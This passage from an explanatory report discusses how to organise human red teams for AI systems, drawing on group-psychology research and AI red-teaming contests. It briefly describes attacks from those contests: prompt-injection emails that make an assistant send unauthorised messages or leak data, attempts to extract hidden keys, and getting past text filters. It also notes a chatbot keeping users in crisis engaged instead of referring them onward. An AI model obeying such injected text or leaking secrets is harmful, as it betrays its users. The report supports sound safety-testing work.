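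The row for country-specific biases fits this explanation. These biases had the lowest acceptance rate in English and the highest in regional languages, as one would expect if the English annotators knew less about them. Alternatively, the models may be worst at handling local prejudices in local languages. The number of flags is slightly better evidence that models behave differently in English and other languages, since it doesn't depend on annotators. Testers flagged 66% more outputs in regional languages than in English, but it is unclear whether they made the same number of attempts in each.

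Comparisons between individual languages are weaker still. IMDA reports relatively high acceptance rates for Korean, Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, and says that models did worse than in English in every language except Mandarin and Hindi. But each country had only one annotator, so a strict annotator could easily make a language look safe. IMDA says that acceptance rates varied with people's preconceptions about bias, and recommends using several annotators.

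Local testers can also flag too much. One flagged a model for suggesting cities in Bihar, an Indian state, to a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner. IMDA thought the flag might be unfair, because many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Other testers forced a model to choose between two groups, and it may simply have picked whichever was named first.

A month after the Singapore event, 308 people from seven countries took part in an online version. Annotators accepted 61% of their flags, compared with 60% of the experts' flags. People may therefore not need a degree in sociology to recognise bias in their own culture, although the two events had different mixes of countries and languages. The experts averaged about 25 accepted flags each and the online participants about six, but the online participants could join and leave whenever they liked over 12 days,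 so the difference is weak evidence about skill.

IMDA has since repeated the exercise, this time to test whether AI applications would leak data. More than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries took part, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages than in English. Recognising a data leak takes less cultural judgement than recognising a biased remark, so this result is harder to attribute to the annotators. A developer that offers a product in Thai should recruit Thai speakers to test it and have more than one of them judge the results.

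### What automated checks missed in religious conversations

Many organisers use software to decide which outputs are harmful, which may miss failures that affected people care about. For *Red teaming with faith leaders*, Lutz and Weyl (2026) held a one-day workshop at Microsoft Research with four Jewish, three Muslim and four Christian leaders. The group tried 738 prompts in 126 scenarios on ChatGPT. They were concerned about invented scripture, answers that might help an abuser claim religious authority, and a tendency to keep people in crisis talking to the chatbot rather than send them to someone in their community. They also found that ChatGPT would offer to pray for a priest but not for a rabbi, a difference that neither would have discovered alone.

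Lutz and Weyl then turned the workshop's scenarios into 671 prompts, ran them on an older model, and had a widely used Microsoft tool score the answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Only 89 answers (13%) scored above zero on any of the four. The tool did not flag the answers to a question about running up credit card debt to prepare for the end of the world or to prompts suggesting that a user had religious delusions.

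Many of the other 87% of answers were probably fine, so they can't all be counted as failures that the tool missed. The participants said that ChatGPT had done better than they expected. They did not rate all 671 answers, so there is no count of the failures the tool missed. Lutz and Weyl also wrote four automated checks based on the leaders' concerns. One found that fewer than half of the answers acknowledged the user's faith, but people may disagree about whether that is a failure.

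Participants found some of the tool's harm scores too high and others too low. The tool gave an answer about a Shia mourning ritual 2 out of 6 for self-harm and violence, though a participant considered the answer fairly balanced. It gave only 1 to an answer about handling dangerous snakes as an act of faith, which worried the leaders. These examples are good evidence that religious knowledge can change which outputs people recognise as harmful, but weak evidence that faith leaders find more failures than other testers would, because no other testers took part.

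### Including affected people because it is fair

If a company's chatbot may insult or mislead a group of people, those people arguably deserve a say in what counts as harm, regardless of how many failures they find. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that public red teaming helps civil society keep some control over how AI is developed and used. They add that in-house teams are too uniform and too attached to their employer's categories of harm to find everything. That claim needs a comparison of what public and in-house teams find, which they don't provide.

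Giving more people a voice and finding more failures can call for different designs. Kennedy and colleagues describe a US exercise that was open to any adult resident and enrolled 457 people. For a later event, the organisers picked red teamers from the 30 highest scorers. This is a sensible way to find more failures, but it may leave out the people the open round was meant to include.

Fairness may also require more than inviting affected people to test. Lutz and Weyl cite earlier work on a "participatory ceiling", in which outsiders can report problems but only developers decide what to do about them. Kim and colleagues ask who benefits when people relive discrimination to improve a company's product. Their participants received $38 for a session of two hours or more, and many said they valued the chance to protect others like them. If a developer includes affected people for the sake of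 fairness, it should pay them properly, tell them about the risks, and give them some influence over which failures it fixes, even if a team without them would have found as many failures.

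## Testing alone, testing together and pooling what was found

An organiser with four red teamers can have them test the model together, or have each test it alone and then combine their lists. In experiments on idea generation, groups working together usually do worse than people who work alone and pool their ideas, although most people would expect the opposite because one person's idea can prompt another's. Experiments on software inspection suggest that meetings find few defects that inspectors hadn't already found alone. Discussion seems more useful for weeding out false alarms and deciding which failures matter, although groups often do the latter badly.

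### Why people have fewer ideas together

Most of the experiments concern brainstorming, which the advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised in the 1950s. Osborn told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and avoid criticism. He claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas this way as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested the claim in 1958 by comparing groups of four who talked with nominal groups, in which four people worked alone and their ideas were pooled. Even with repeated ideas counted only once, the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many.

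*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments comparing groups that brainstormed together with nominal groups, whose members worked alone and had their ideas pooled. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. Miller (2009) found a sizeable advantage for nominal groups in data from 105 student groups. These results are about ideas rather than failures, but a red teamer usually needs an idea of what to try before finding a failure.

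Psychologists had offered three explanations for the gap. People in a group may make less effort because nobody can tell who contributed what, they may hold back for fear of looking foolish, or they may lose ideas while waiting to speak. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out which mattered most.

To study effort, the researchers gave 48 schoolboys 15 minutes to suggest ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some boys expected the researchers to assess each person's ideas, which makes it harder to coast, while others expected them to assess the group's total. Expecting a personal assessment raised the output of talking groups from 24 ideas to 32, and that of nominal groups from 65 to 84. So effort mattered, but talking groups that expected a personal assessment still produced only about half as many ideas as nominal groups that didn't.

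People also produced fewer ideas when they expected to be judged. In an experiment with 36 students working alone, those who believed that judges or fellow students would evaluate them produced about 26 ideas per topic, compared with about 47 for the rest. But this doesn't show that fear of judgement explains the gap between groups and individuals. If it did, members of talking groups would already feel judged, so outside judges should affect them less than they affect people working alone. A further experiment found a difference in that direction, but with only 16 groups it was too small to distinguish from chance.

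The last experiment isolated the effect of waiting to speak. Sixty students, in groups of four, suggested ways to reduce unemployment. In some groups, members sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when a member was talking, and they could speak only when nobody else was. Other groups had the same lights but could ignore them.

| Condition | Different ideas per group of four |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
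| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing nothing | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights on but ignored | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | 106 |

Students who had to take turns produced about half as many ideas as the others, or fewer, even when they couldn't hear anyone. There were only three groups in each condition, so the differences among the top three rows mean little, but the gap between those rows and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. Talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups, so lack of time was not the problem. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that the delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of the next one. According to a 2010 review of this research, *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, later experiments supported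 this and also suggested that other people's ideas can stimulate one's own. Groups might therefore gain from exchanging ideas if nobody had to wait.

Some researchers doubted that waiting was the main cause. *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) cites a 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas, which also found that talking groups produced fewer and worse ideas than nominal ones. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing. Mullen and colleagues argued that social pressure explained this pattern better than waiting, but Stroebe and Diehl criticised their analysis the same year. The experiment with the lights seems to be better evidence, because it changed the waiting and kept most other things constant, while a meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways at once. The disagreement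 matters in practice because giving everyone a keyboard removes the waiting but may not remove the social pressure.

In *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, Dennis and Valacich (1999) concluded that small groups do no better exchanging typed ideas than working separately, and possibly worse, but that groups of nine or more do better. Pinsonneault, Barki and colleagues replied that the existing evidence did not justify the conclusion about large groups. A red team of four therefore has little reason to expect more ideas from a shared chat channel, and it is unclear whether a team of twenty would benefit from one.

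### Working less because others are working

Psychologists call the loss of effort in groups social loafing. Karau and Williams (1993) pooled 78 studies of it, covering both mental tasks and physical ones such as clapping and pulling a rope. They found a standardised difference of 0.44, so the average person working individually does better than about 67% of people whose work is combined into a group total. Loafing was weaker when others could evaluate each person's contribution, when the task mattered to people, and when they valued the group.

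Working separately doesn't prevent loafing. In an experiment by Harkins and Petty that Diehl and Stroebe describe, people wrote down uses for an object and dropped their ideas anonymously into a common box. Those who believed each member had a different object produced more ideas than those who believed everyone had the same one. So people seem to loaf partly because they expect others to cover for them. A crowdworker who knows hundreds of others are attacking the same chatbot may loaf for the same reason.

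Recording who found each failure should reduce loafing, but it could also make people more afraid of being judged. Diehl and Stroebe saw both effects and suggested that they depend on what people think the assessor wants. Their students produced more when they expected someone to count their ideas and less when they expected someone to judge the ideas' quality. An organiser might therefore record names but tell red teamers that odd and failed attempts are welcome. This is an inference from laboratory groups. Rewarding the number of successes also has the drawback described earlier, that people repeat what already works.

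### One screen or four

A red team sharing one screen can try only one thing at a time, a problem that brainstorming groups don't have. Suppose a session allows 30 attempts an hour and each attempt has a 1% chance of triggering a particular failure. In an hour, four people with separate sessions make 120 attempts and have a 70% chance of triggering the failure. Four people sharing a screen make 30 attempts and have a 26% chance. Sharing a screen would match working separately only if discussion made each attempt about four times as likely to succeed.

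Discussion might sometimes achieve this. A red team sees the model's answer at once and can decide together what to try next, whereas a brainstorming group doesn't learn during the session whether its ideas are good. An attack that takes many careful steps might benefit more from three people's advice than from three more beginners making separate attempts. The healthcare workshop also had good reason to use interacting groups, because engineers working alone could not have recognised some of the wrong answers.

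But a clinician can also help by reading the engineers' transcripts afterwards, so the engineers don't have to stop while the clinician thinks. Sharing one screen makes more sense when the organiser can't spare the time for this, or when the red teamers need to learn from a clinician as they go.

### Whether fault-finders need a meeting

Software inspection is closer to red teaming than brainstorming is. In the traditional method, which Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, several people read a document or some code and then meet to go through it. Many engineers believed that reviewers found defects in the meeting that none of them would have noticed alone.

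Votta (1993) concluded that most inspections probably don't need a meeting. In the inspections he studied at AT&T, inspectors found only about 4% of the defects at the meeting. They had already found the rest while reading on their own. Meetings also delayed projects, because people had to find a time when they were all free.

Meetings can also lose defects. Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students inspect software specifications in teams of three, first alone and then at a meeting. At the meetings, the teams found a few new defects but left out about as many that a member had already found. Teammates may have talked the member out of a real defect, or the member may have forgotten to mention it.

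Porter and Johnson (1997) compared two experiments that they had run independently, both with student groups of three. In both experiments, groups that met did not detect significantly more defects than groups whose members kept working separately. Meetings did help to remove false alarms, which are reports of defects that don't exist. Participants in Johnson's experiment also preferred meeting, though it took more of their time.

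Whether this benefit justifies a meeting depends on how much work false alarms create. Suppose four red teamers submit 60 reports, 40 of which describe real failures and 20 of which are false alarms. At a one-hour meeting, they discard 15 of the false alarms and, by mistake, two of the real failures. If the developer needs half an hour to investigate each report, the meeting saves the developer 8.5 hours and takes four hours of the team's time. That is worthwhile if the two lost failures are minor, but not if either could kill somebody. The team can avoid most of the risk by marking reports as doubtful instead of deleting them.

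The comparison with software is imperfect because programmers can often settle a dispute by running the code, while red teamers may never agree on what is harmful. A meeting could therefore discard a minority opinion as a false alarm, which is why STAR kept all of its raters' scores. AI systems also give different answers on different tries, so someone who can't reproduce a failure may wrongly conclude that a colleague imagined it.

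### When each member knows part of the answer

Meetings would be more valuable if people used them to share what only they know. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, which are problems where a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that different members hold.

Suppose three red teamers have found two failures in a bank's chatbot and must tell the bank which one to fix first. The chatbot sometimes swears at customers, and it once revealed a stranger's postcode. All three know that the swearing is easy to trigger, happens in several languages and has attracted a journalist's attention. All they have in common about the postcode is that the leak happened. But each of them also knows something that the others don't:

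| Member | What only this member knows about the leak |
|---|---|
| Security tester | It can be repeated at will |
| Former call-centre worker | Bank staff accept a postcode as proof of identity |
| Lawyer | The bank must report each leak to a regulator |

Each member knows the same three reasons to put the swearing first, and two reasons to put the leak first. Together they know three reasons for the swearing and four for the leak. If they begin by voting, they will all choose the swearing and may never discover that they should have chosen the leak.

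Stasser and Titus (1985) ran the original experiment with groups of four students choosing between three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on all the facts combined. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, at most about a quarter of groups did, although the members still had all the facts between them. These groups mostly discussed what every member already knew.

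Many later studies have confirmed this. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that pooled more of their information made better decisions. Talking by computer rather than face to face made no clear difference, so moving a discussion online is unlikely to solve the problem.

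Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) looked at a wider range of teams, 4,795 in 72 studies, and found a correlation of 0.42 between information sharing and team performance. If both follow a bell curve, a team in the top half for sharing has about a 64% chance of being in the top half for performance. The correlation was 0.50 for sharing facts that only some members knew and 0.32 for talking openly in general. Teams shared more when their discussion had a structure and less when their members knew different things. The second finding is discouraging for mixed red teams, which are meant to bring together people who know different things.

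These correlations may overstate how much sharing helps, because a team that is doing well may talk more freely as a result. The hidden-profile experiments don't have this weakness, but they use problems designed so that the shared facts mislead people. In real red teams, the facts everybody knows probably point to the right answer more often than not. Nobody knows how often a red team faces a hidden profile.

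Hidden profiles can also arise during the search. One red teamer might notice that an AI assistant opens files from strangers, and another might notice that it sends files without asking permission. Either observation might seem too minor to report, but together they show how a stranger could steal documents. If the organiser collects only confirmed failures, nobody will put the two together. So a nominal group should record suspicious behaviour as well as failures, and someone should read all of it.

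People also seem to be poor at choosing among their own ideas. The 2010 review mentioned above reports that brainstormers prefer feasible ideas to original ones. In a 2006 experiment by Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, nominal groups produced more ideas than talking groups, and more original ones, but the ideas they selected were no better. Neither kind of group chose significantly better than chance. A red team could find a strange and serious failure and leave it out of its report in favour of more familiar ones. Searching separately gives the developer a longer list, but the benefit may disappear if the team picks its top five carelessly.

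### Forecasting teams that beat individuals

The best evidence in favour of interacting teams comes from a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services. Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to forecast political and economic events either alone or in online teams. The teams were more accurate. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock, who helped to lead the project, and Gardner put the teams' advantage in the first year at 23%. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the teams did better because better forecasters chose to join them.

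These teams avoided most of the problems of a brainstorming group. Members posted comments on a website whenever they liked, so nobody had to wait for a turn. Each member gave a separate forecast that the researchers could score, so there was less chance to loaf. Members also had months to find relevant news and explain their reasoning to each other. The result shows that people can gain from collaboration that lets them think separately. It is weaker evidence that they would gain from a two-hour session around a table.

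The task also differed from red teaming. A forecasting team succeeds if its members all agree on the right probability, but a red team needs to find many different failures, and if its members all agree on where to look, they will miss any that are elsewhere. Judging how likely or how harmful a failure would be in ordinary use does resemble forecasting, so the tournament is a good reason to let red teamers read each other's arguments at that step and then revise their own ratings.

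### What contests with team entries can show

Several AI red-teaming contests have accepted team entries, but the four considered here do not seem to offer a direct test of teamwork. None appears to have published results by team size, and in each, people chose their own teams or the organisers picked strong performers.

In HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest with more than 2,800 participants, people could enter alone or in groups of up to four. They tried to make language models print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days and that nobody solved the tenth. Some teams, including one of the leading ones, built software to test attempts on a large scale and share them among members. This is weak evidence that sharing helps, because the organisers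 asked only the top three teams to describe their strategies, and less successful teams may have shared just as much.

The released data can't settle it either. Of the attempts submitted for scoring, 83% succeeded, compared with about 8% of practice attempts. Contestants submitted what had already worked, so the practice attempts are a better record of how they searched for successful attacks. The practice dataset is also larger, with 560,161 attempts, but it is completely anonymous, so nobody can tell which attempts came from the same team.

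In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, teams wrote defences to stop a model from revealing a secret and then attacked each other's. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that 163 teams registered, 65 of them appear in the attack data, 35 broke at least one of the 44 defences, and every defence was eventually broken.

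Their paper also counts how many defences each user and each team attacked and broke. The figures below are totals across all users or all teams, so a defence that ten teams attacked counts ten times.

| Counted by | Defences attacked | Defences broken | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1,800 | 747 | 41.5% |
| Team | 1,186 | 610 | 51.4% |

On average, about 1.5 members of a team worked on each defence the team attacked. Teams broke a larger share of defences than individual users did, as expected if some defences had two attackers. If each defence had either one or two attackers from a team, and they worked independently with the same chance of success, the teams would have broken about 54%. They actually broke 51%, so there is no sign that teammates achieved much more together than they would have separately.

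This calculation is only suggestive. A second member may have joined mainly when a defence was hard, which would make teamwork look less useful than it was. Or a member may have passed a working attack to a teammate, who used it on the same defence and added a success to the users' total but not to the team's. The totals imply that 137 of the 747 individual successes, or 18%, were on defences that a teammate also broke. The chats in the released dataset are labelled by attacking team, so researchers could at least check how often different teams used similar attacks.

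In another contest, LLMail-Inject, people wrote emails designed to make an AI assistant send an unauthorised message. The main phase had 621 registered participants in 292 teams, or about two people per team (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). The teams made 370,724 submissions, and fewer than 1% succeeded. A second phase against stronger defences attracted another 110 teams.

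Abdelnabi and colleagues calculate what share of the teams that attempted a level of the contest eventually solved it. They use this measure alongside attack success rates because teams often kept working on one level before taking a successful approach to others. For tasks in which the assistant also had to leak a figure from another email, the share was 60% with one of the two models when a text filter guarded the assistant, and 17% when all the defences worked together. The measure counts each team once per level, however many attempts it makes, but like other counts of goals achieved at least once, it favours larger teams.

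Teams that got past the text filter needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success, but the number varied widely, with a standard deviation of 426. Most teams must have needed far fewer than 89, and a few must have needed thousands. It would be useful to know whether the quick teams were large, experienced or lucky.

The released records include an anonymous team number and the time of each submission, but the description of the data doesn't mention team size. If the organisers added it, researchers could pool the levels solved by three randomly chosen solo entrants and compare the result with that of an actual team of three. If each solo entrant has a 30% chance of solving a level, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three working separately will solve it. A real team of three that solved it 50% of the time would therefore do better than one solo entrant but worse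 than three working separately.

Such a comparison should use teams and solo entrants who made similar numbers of submissions, because a team may have done better simply by working longer. It would still not control for differences in skill between people who enter with friends and people who enter alone. Nearly every level had the same goal, making the assistant send an email, so the comparison would show whether teams are better at achieving a known goal but not whether they find more kinds of failure.

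The 2024 exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, came closer to an open search. The organisers drew red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the open US exercise described earlier and had them work in teams on several AI systems. *Wired* reported in 2025 that in two days they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. That figure is for the whole event, so it can't show whether the teams did better than the same people would have separately. High scorers would probably have found a lot either way.

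### Search separately, then compare notes

The evidence favours having red teamers search separately and then pool their results in a structured way. The benefit of searching separately is inferred from similar fault-finding tasks, with some support from laboratory studies in which groups only listed ideas. The evidence for structured pooling is less closely related to red teaming, since it comes from ordinary work teams and from groups of students choosing between imaginary candidates. Nobody seems to have tested either part by assigning AI red teamers to work together or apart.

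Each red teamer would have a separate session and write down suspicious behaviour as well as clear failures. Someone would merge the lists before any discussion, so that no finding is lost because its finder kept quiet. Members would then try to reproduce the failures others found and separately rate their severity. The meeting could be short and deal mainly with failures they rated differently. Before anyone argues for a ranking, each member should say what they know that the others might not, since groups tend to spend their time on facts everyone already knows.

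Testing separately should help most when each person can think of things to try and recognise a failure, and when the developer wants a long list of different failures. It should help less when a single attack takes days and needs several skills, or when newcomers would waste most of their session without advice. Even then, two pairs in separate sessions are probably better than four people in one session. The brainstorming experiments that found no loss from talking all used groups of two.

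## Dividing the work, giving instructions and learning between rounds

Red teamers who search separately still need an organiser to decide where each of them looks, what instructions to give them, and what to change when results come in. Suppose a travel company gives six red teamers two days to test an AI assistant that books trips, issues refunds and answers questions about visas. The organiser sets the scope, assigns areas, has the red teamers compare notes after testing, and reassigns them for the second day.

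Psychologists call such activities team processes and usually distinguish three kinds. Transition processes happen between periods of work, when a team analyses its task, sets goals and makes a plan. Action processes happen during the work, when members coordinate with each other and help colleagues who are stuck. Interpersonal processes, such as managing conflict, can happen at any time. *Complex Problem Solving in Teams* illustrates transition processes with a forest firefighting team that decides to save as many houses and as much vegetation as possible and sends its members in different directions.

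*A meta-analysis of teamwork processes* (LePine, Piccolo and colleagues, 2008) found support for these three groups and for a single general factor behind them, so teams that plan well also tend to coordinate well. The estimated correlation of planning and action processes with team performance was 0.29. The link depended somewhat on team size and on how much members relied on one another, so it may not hold for crowdworkers who never meet.

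*The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence on whether good teamwork causes good results. It combines controlled studies of 72 teamwork training programmes. The training had medium-sized benefits for both teamwork and performance. Teamwork therefore probably improves results in ordinary teams, but none of this evidence comes from people trying to break an AI system.

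### Setting the scope

The travel company's red teamers may disagree about what their job is. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate collections of prompts for red teaming. Their professional backgrounds influenced whether they saw the work as exploring what a model might do or as classifying its outputs. They also tended to overlook who would use the model and in what circumstances. The interviews can't show which view helps people find more failures, but they suggest that an organiser shouldn't assume everyone understands the job the same way.

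Team researchers would say that such a group lacks a shared mental model, a common understanding of the task and of how members will work together. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of this and related kinds of team knowledge. Shared mental models correlated with team performance at 0.32. The correlation was similar whether researchers measured how closely members agreed (0.30) or how closely their understanding matched that of experts or some other standard (0.34). A later analysis by Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) confirmed the 2010 findings.

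Members of a red team should agree on what counts as a failure, but it helps if they disagree about where to look for one. If one member counts a rude reply as a failure and another ignores it, the organiser can't combine their reports properly. But if all six believe the refund system is the weak point, they may all search there and miss a serious error about visas. The organiser could ask each person to write down, before any discussion, what would count as a failure and where they would look first. The group should then try to settle any disagreements about what counts as a failure.

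### What the wording of instructions changes

The organiser then has to put the scope into words. Feffer and colleagues tested how much the wording matters, using AI models as the attackers. They took instructions from five real exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A language model rewrote each set of instructions for each of three areas of risk: physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy. For each area, it wrote a broad version, a narrower one and one with a specific example of harm. The narrower version for physical harm, for instance, was about loss of life. This produced 45 sets of instructions.

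An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each of the 45 sets, and an automated method refined them. The researchers used the prompts against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. They dropped technical failures, and a separate model judged whether each of the remaining 20,812 attacks had succeeded. The attacker, the refinement method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
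|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% broad, 16.1% narrower, 17.3% specific |

The effect of more detailed instructions varied by type of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% with broad instructions to 12.5% with specific ones. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% with broad instructions to 16.0% with narrower ones, then rose to 22.7% with specific ones. An organiser therefore can't assume that more specific instructions will produce more successes, or fewer.

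The area of risk mattered almost as much as the choice of target model. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the area named in the instructions multiplied or divided the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Increases of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%. So if two companies' red teams report different success rates, the reason may be what the testers were asked to look for rather than how safe the models are. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target.

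The results for examples and definitions are much less certain than one would expect from 22,500 attacks. The researchers varied the area of risk and the level of detail deliberately, but examples and definitions came with the original instructions. Only Anthropic's and AISI's instructions included examples, and only Meta's and AISI's included definitions. Since AISI's instructions count towards both the 21.7% and the 15.1%, the gap between those figures comes entirely from the difference between Anthropic's instructions and Meta's. Meta's also told testers to avoid clearly offensive wording and limited messages to 30 words, while Anthropic's had no such rules, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

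It is also unclear whether people would respond the same way. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions may have triggered refusals by the AI systems, which would not happen with human attackers. People can draw on experience that the instructions don't mention, or ask the organiser to explain a confusing sentence. They can also get bored and copy the same example repeatedly. Copying might raise the attack success rate while reducing the number of distinct failures, which the experiment did not count. The researchers describe their simulations as a reason to study human red teamers, not a substitute for it.

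Until someone repeats the experiment with people, an organiser might give examples of several very different failures and ask for failures unlike any of them. Leaving out definitions because of this experiment would be unwise, since people who judge outputs need to agree on what they are judging. The organiser should also publish or at least describe the instructions so that others can interpret the results.

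### Assigning areas

The obvious way to divide the work is by expertise. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned workshop where participants with similar expertise would test a chatbot together and write a one-page report. At the travel company, a former immigration adviser might cover visas and a security tester payment details.

Dividing the work like this is more useful if members also know who knows what, which is called transactive memory. The security tester can then take a strange answer about visas to the right colleague. In the analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, transactive memory predicted performance better than shared mental models did, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.26 for objective measures of performance. Specialised knowledge in the team had a correlation with performance of only 0.29, compared with 0.47 for broader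 measures of transactive memory. The 0.29 comes from five samples, but it fits the idea that specialists help more when their colleagues know about their expertise and use it.

These correlations probably overstate the benefit for a new red team. Teams that have worked together for years tend to know each other's strengths, but they may also perform well for other reasons. Six strangers can't develop much transactive memory in two days. The organiser can partly make up for this by giving everyone a list of who knows what and encouraging them to send puzzling transcripts to the right person. This might help even a nominal group, but nobody seems to have tested it.

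*Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues, 2018) gives some evidence from a setting closer to red teaming. It followed eight teams of eight students for two days. The students were defenders who had to keep a fictional company's network running while a red team attacked it. Observers rated their teamwork, and the students reported their experience and the roles they filled.

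Teams that filled more roles scored much higher on keeping services running. When the researchers considered roles, experience and collaboration together, only the number of roles clearly predicted this score. But the number of roles had almost no relationship with the score for incident response, which was the part of the contest most like red teaming and depended on noticing attacks and documenting them properly. The number of roles measures how many kinds of work a team covered, so it can't show whether each person should stick to one kind.

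The study is too small to settle much. With eight teams, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The study also can't show whether leadership helps, because the observers' ratings of leadership and collaboration had a correlation of 0.95. The researchers could not separate the two, so they left leadership out of their main analysis. Good leaders may have made their teams collaborate, or observers who liked a team may have given it high marks for everything.

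### Fixed areas or free search

Assigning areas to testers prevents two people from searching the same place while nobody searches another. It can also direct attention to harms that testers would otherwise neglect, as the specific instructions in Google DeepMind's STAR exercise seem to have done. But a list of areas contains only what the organiser thought of. A red teamer assigned to test a travel assistant's handling of refunds all day may never discover that it sends one customer's itinerary to another.

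A simple model shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the company lists six areas, each containing one failure, and a tester who spends a day on an area has a 50% chance of finding its failure. If each of the six testers takes a different area, they find an average of three failures. If each picks an area at random, the chance that they find any particular one is

1 − (1 − 0.5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.41

so they find an average of only 2.44. But suppose the system also has failures outside the list. Each person who searches freely has a 10% chance of stumbling on any one of these, compared with 2% for someone who sticks to an assigned area. The table shows the average number of failures the team finds in a day. In the last column, people spend half the day on assigned areas and the other half searching freely.

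| Unlisted failures in the system | Fixed areas | Free search | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.44 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 3.11 | 2.91 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 3.38 | 3.49 |
| 4 | 3.46 | 4.31 | 4.11 |

Fixed areas work best if the organiser's list is complete, and free search works best if the list misses a lot. Splitting the time between them works best when the list is only partly complete, and is never far behind the better of the other two. It is therefore a sensible choice when the organiser doesn't know how complete the list is, as is usual with a new product.

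The numbers are invented, and real people don't choose areas at random. Testers under time pressure have returned to areas where failures came easily, so free search may cover even less of the list than in the model. But people may also choose the areas they know best, which would raise their chance of finding something. Splitting the time also leaves less of it for testing if each area takes half a day to learn.

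### Testing and comparing notes

Six people in separate sessions need little coordination while they test, but they do need a shared record of what they have tried, partly so that the organiser can notice when someone has run out of ideas. The record should be brief because updating it takes time away from testing. The organiser might hide testers' findings from each other until the end of the day to keep their searches independent.

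The team can then hold a debrief, a structured discussion of what happened and what to change. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples, with 2,136 participants or teams. They counted a discussion as a debrief only if people took an active part, aimed to learn rather than judge, discussed specific events, and drew on more than one source of information.

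Debriefs had an average effect of d = 0.67, which means that the average team that debriefed would do better than about 75% of teams that didn't, compared with 50% if debriefs had no effect. The paper describes this as a 25% improvement, but the figure appears to be this change in rank, so a red team should not expect debriefs to help it find 25% more failures.

Three samples had unusually large effects, and the average falls to 0.54 without them. The average for teams that focused on improving as a team falls from 0.66 to 0.45. Many studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, so the effect may arise because better-run teams were more likely to hold them. But studies that compared different groups and studies that compared the same people before and after gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

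The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes, and longer ones were not clearly more effective. Debriefs with a facilitator had an average effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. Excluding the three unusual samples lowers the average for facilitated debriefs to 0.53. A facilitator may well help, but probably by less than the difference between 0.75 and 0.25.

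Most of these studies used simulations, and more than half came from medicine. A medical team in a simulation can usually find out whether it gave the right treatment, but a red team doesn't know which failures it missed, so it may conclude that its methods worked well when they didn't. Debriefs will probably therefore help red teamers share useful methods more than they help them notice the kinds of failure they miss. The organiser could improve the feedback by planting a few known failures in a test version of the system and revealing them at the debrief.

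*Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends that the leader recap events, ask what went well and what could improve, avoid blaming individuals, and finish with lessons and goals. A red team should also ask about odd behaviour that nobody has reported as a failure, since two members may each have noticed part of the same problem. It should ask which areas people avoided and why. At the travel company, someone might admit they skipped questions about travelling with a disability because they didn't know enough to judge the answers.

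### Reassigning people

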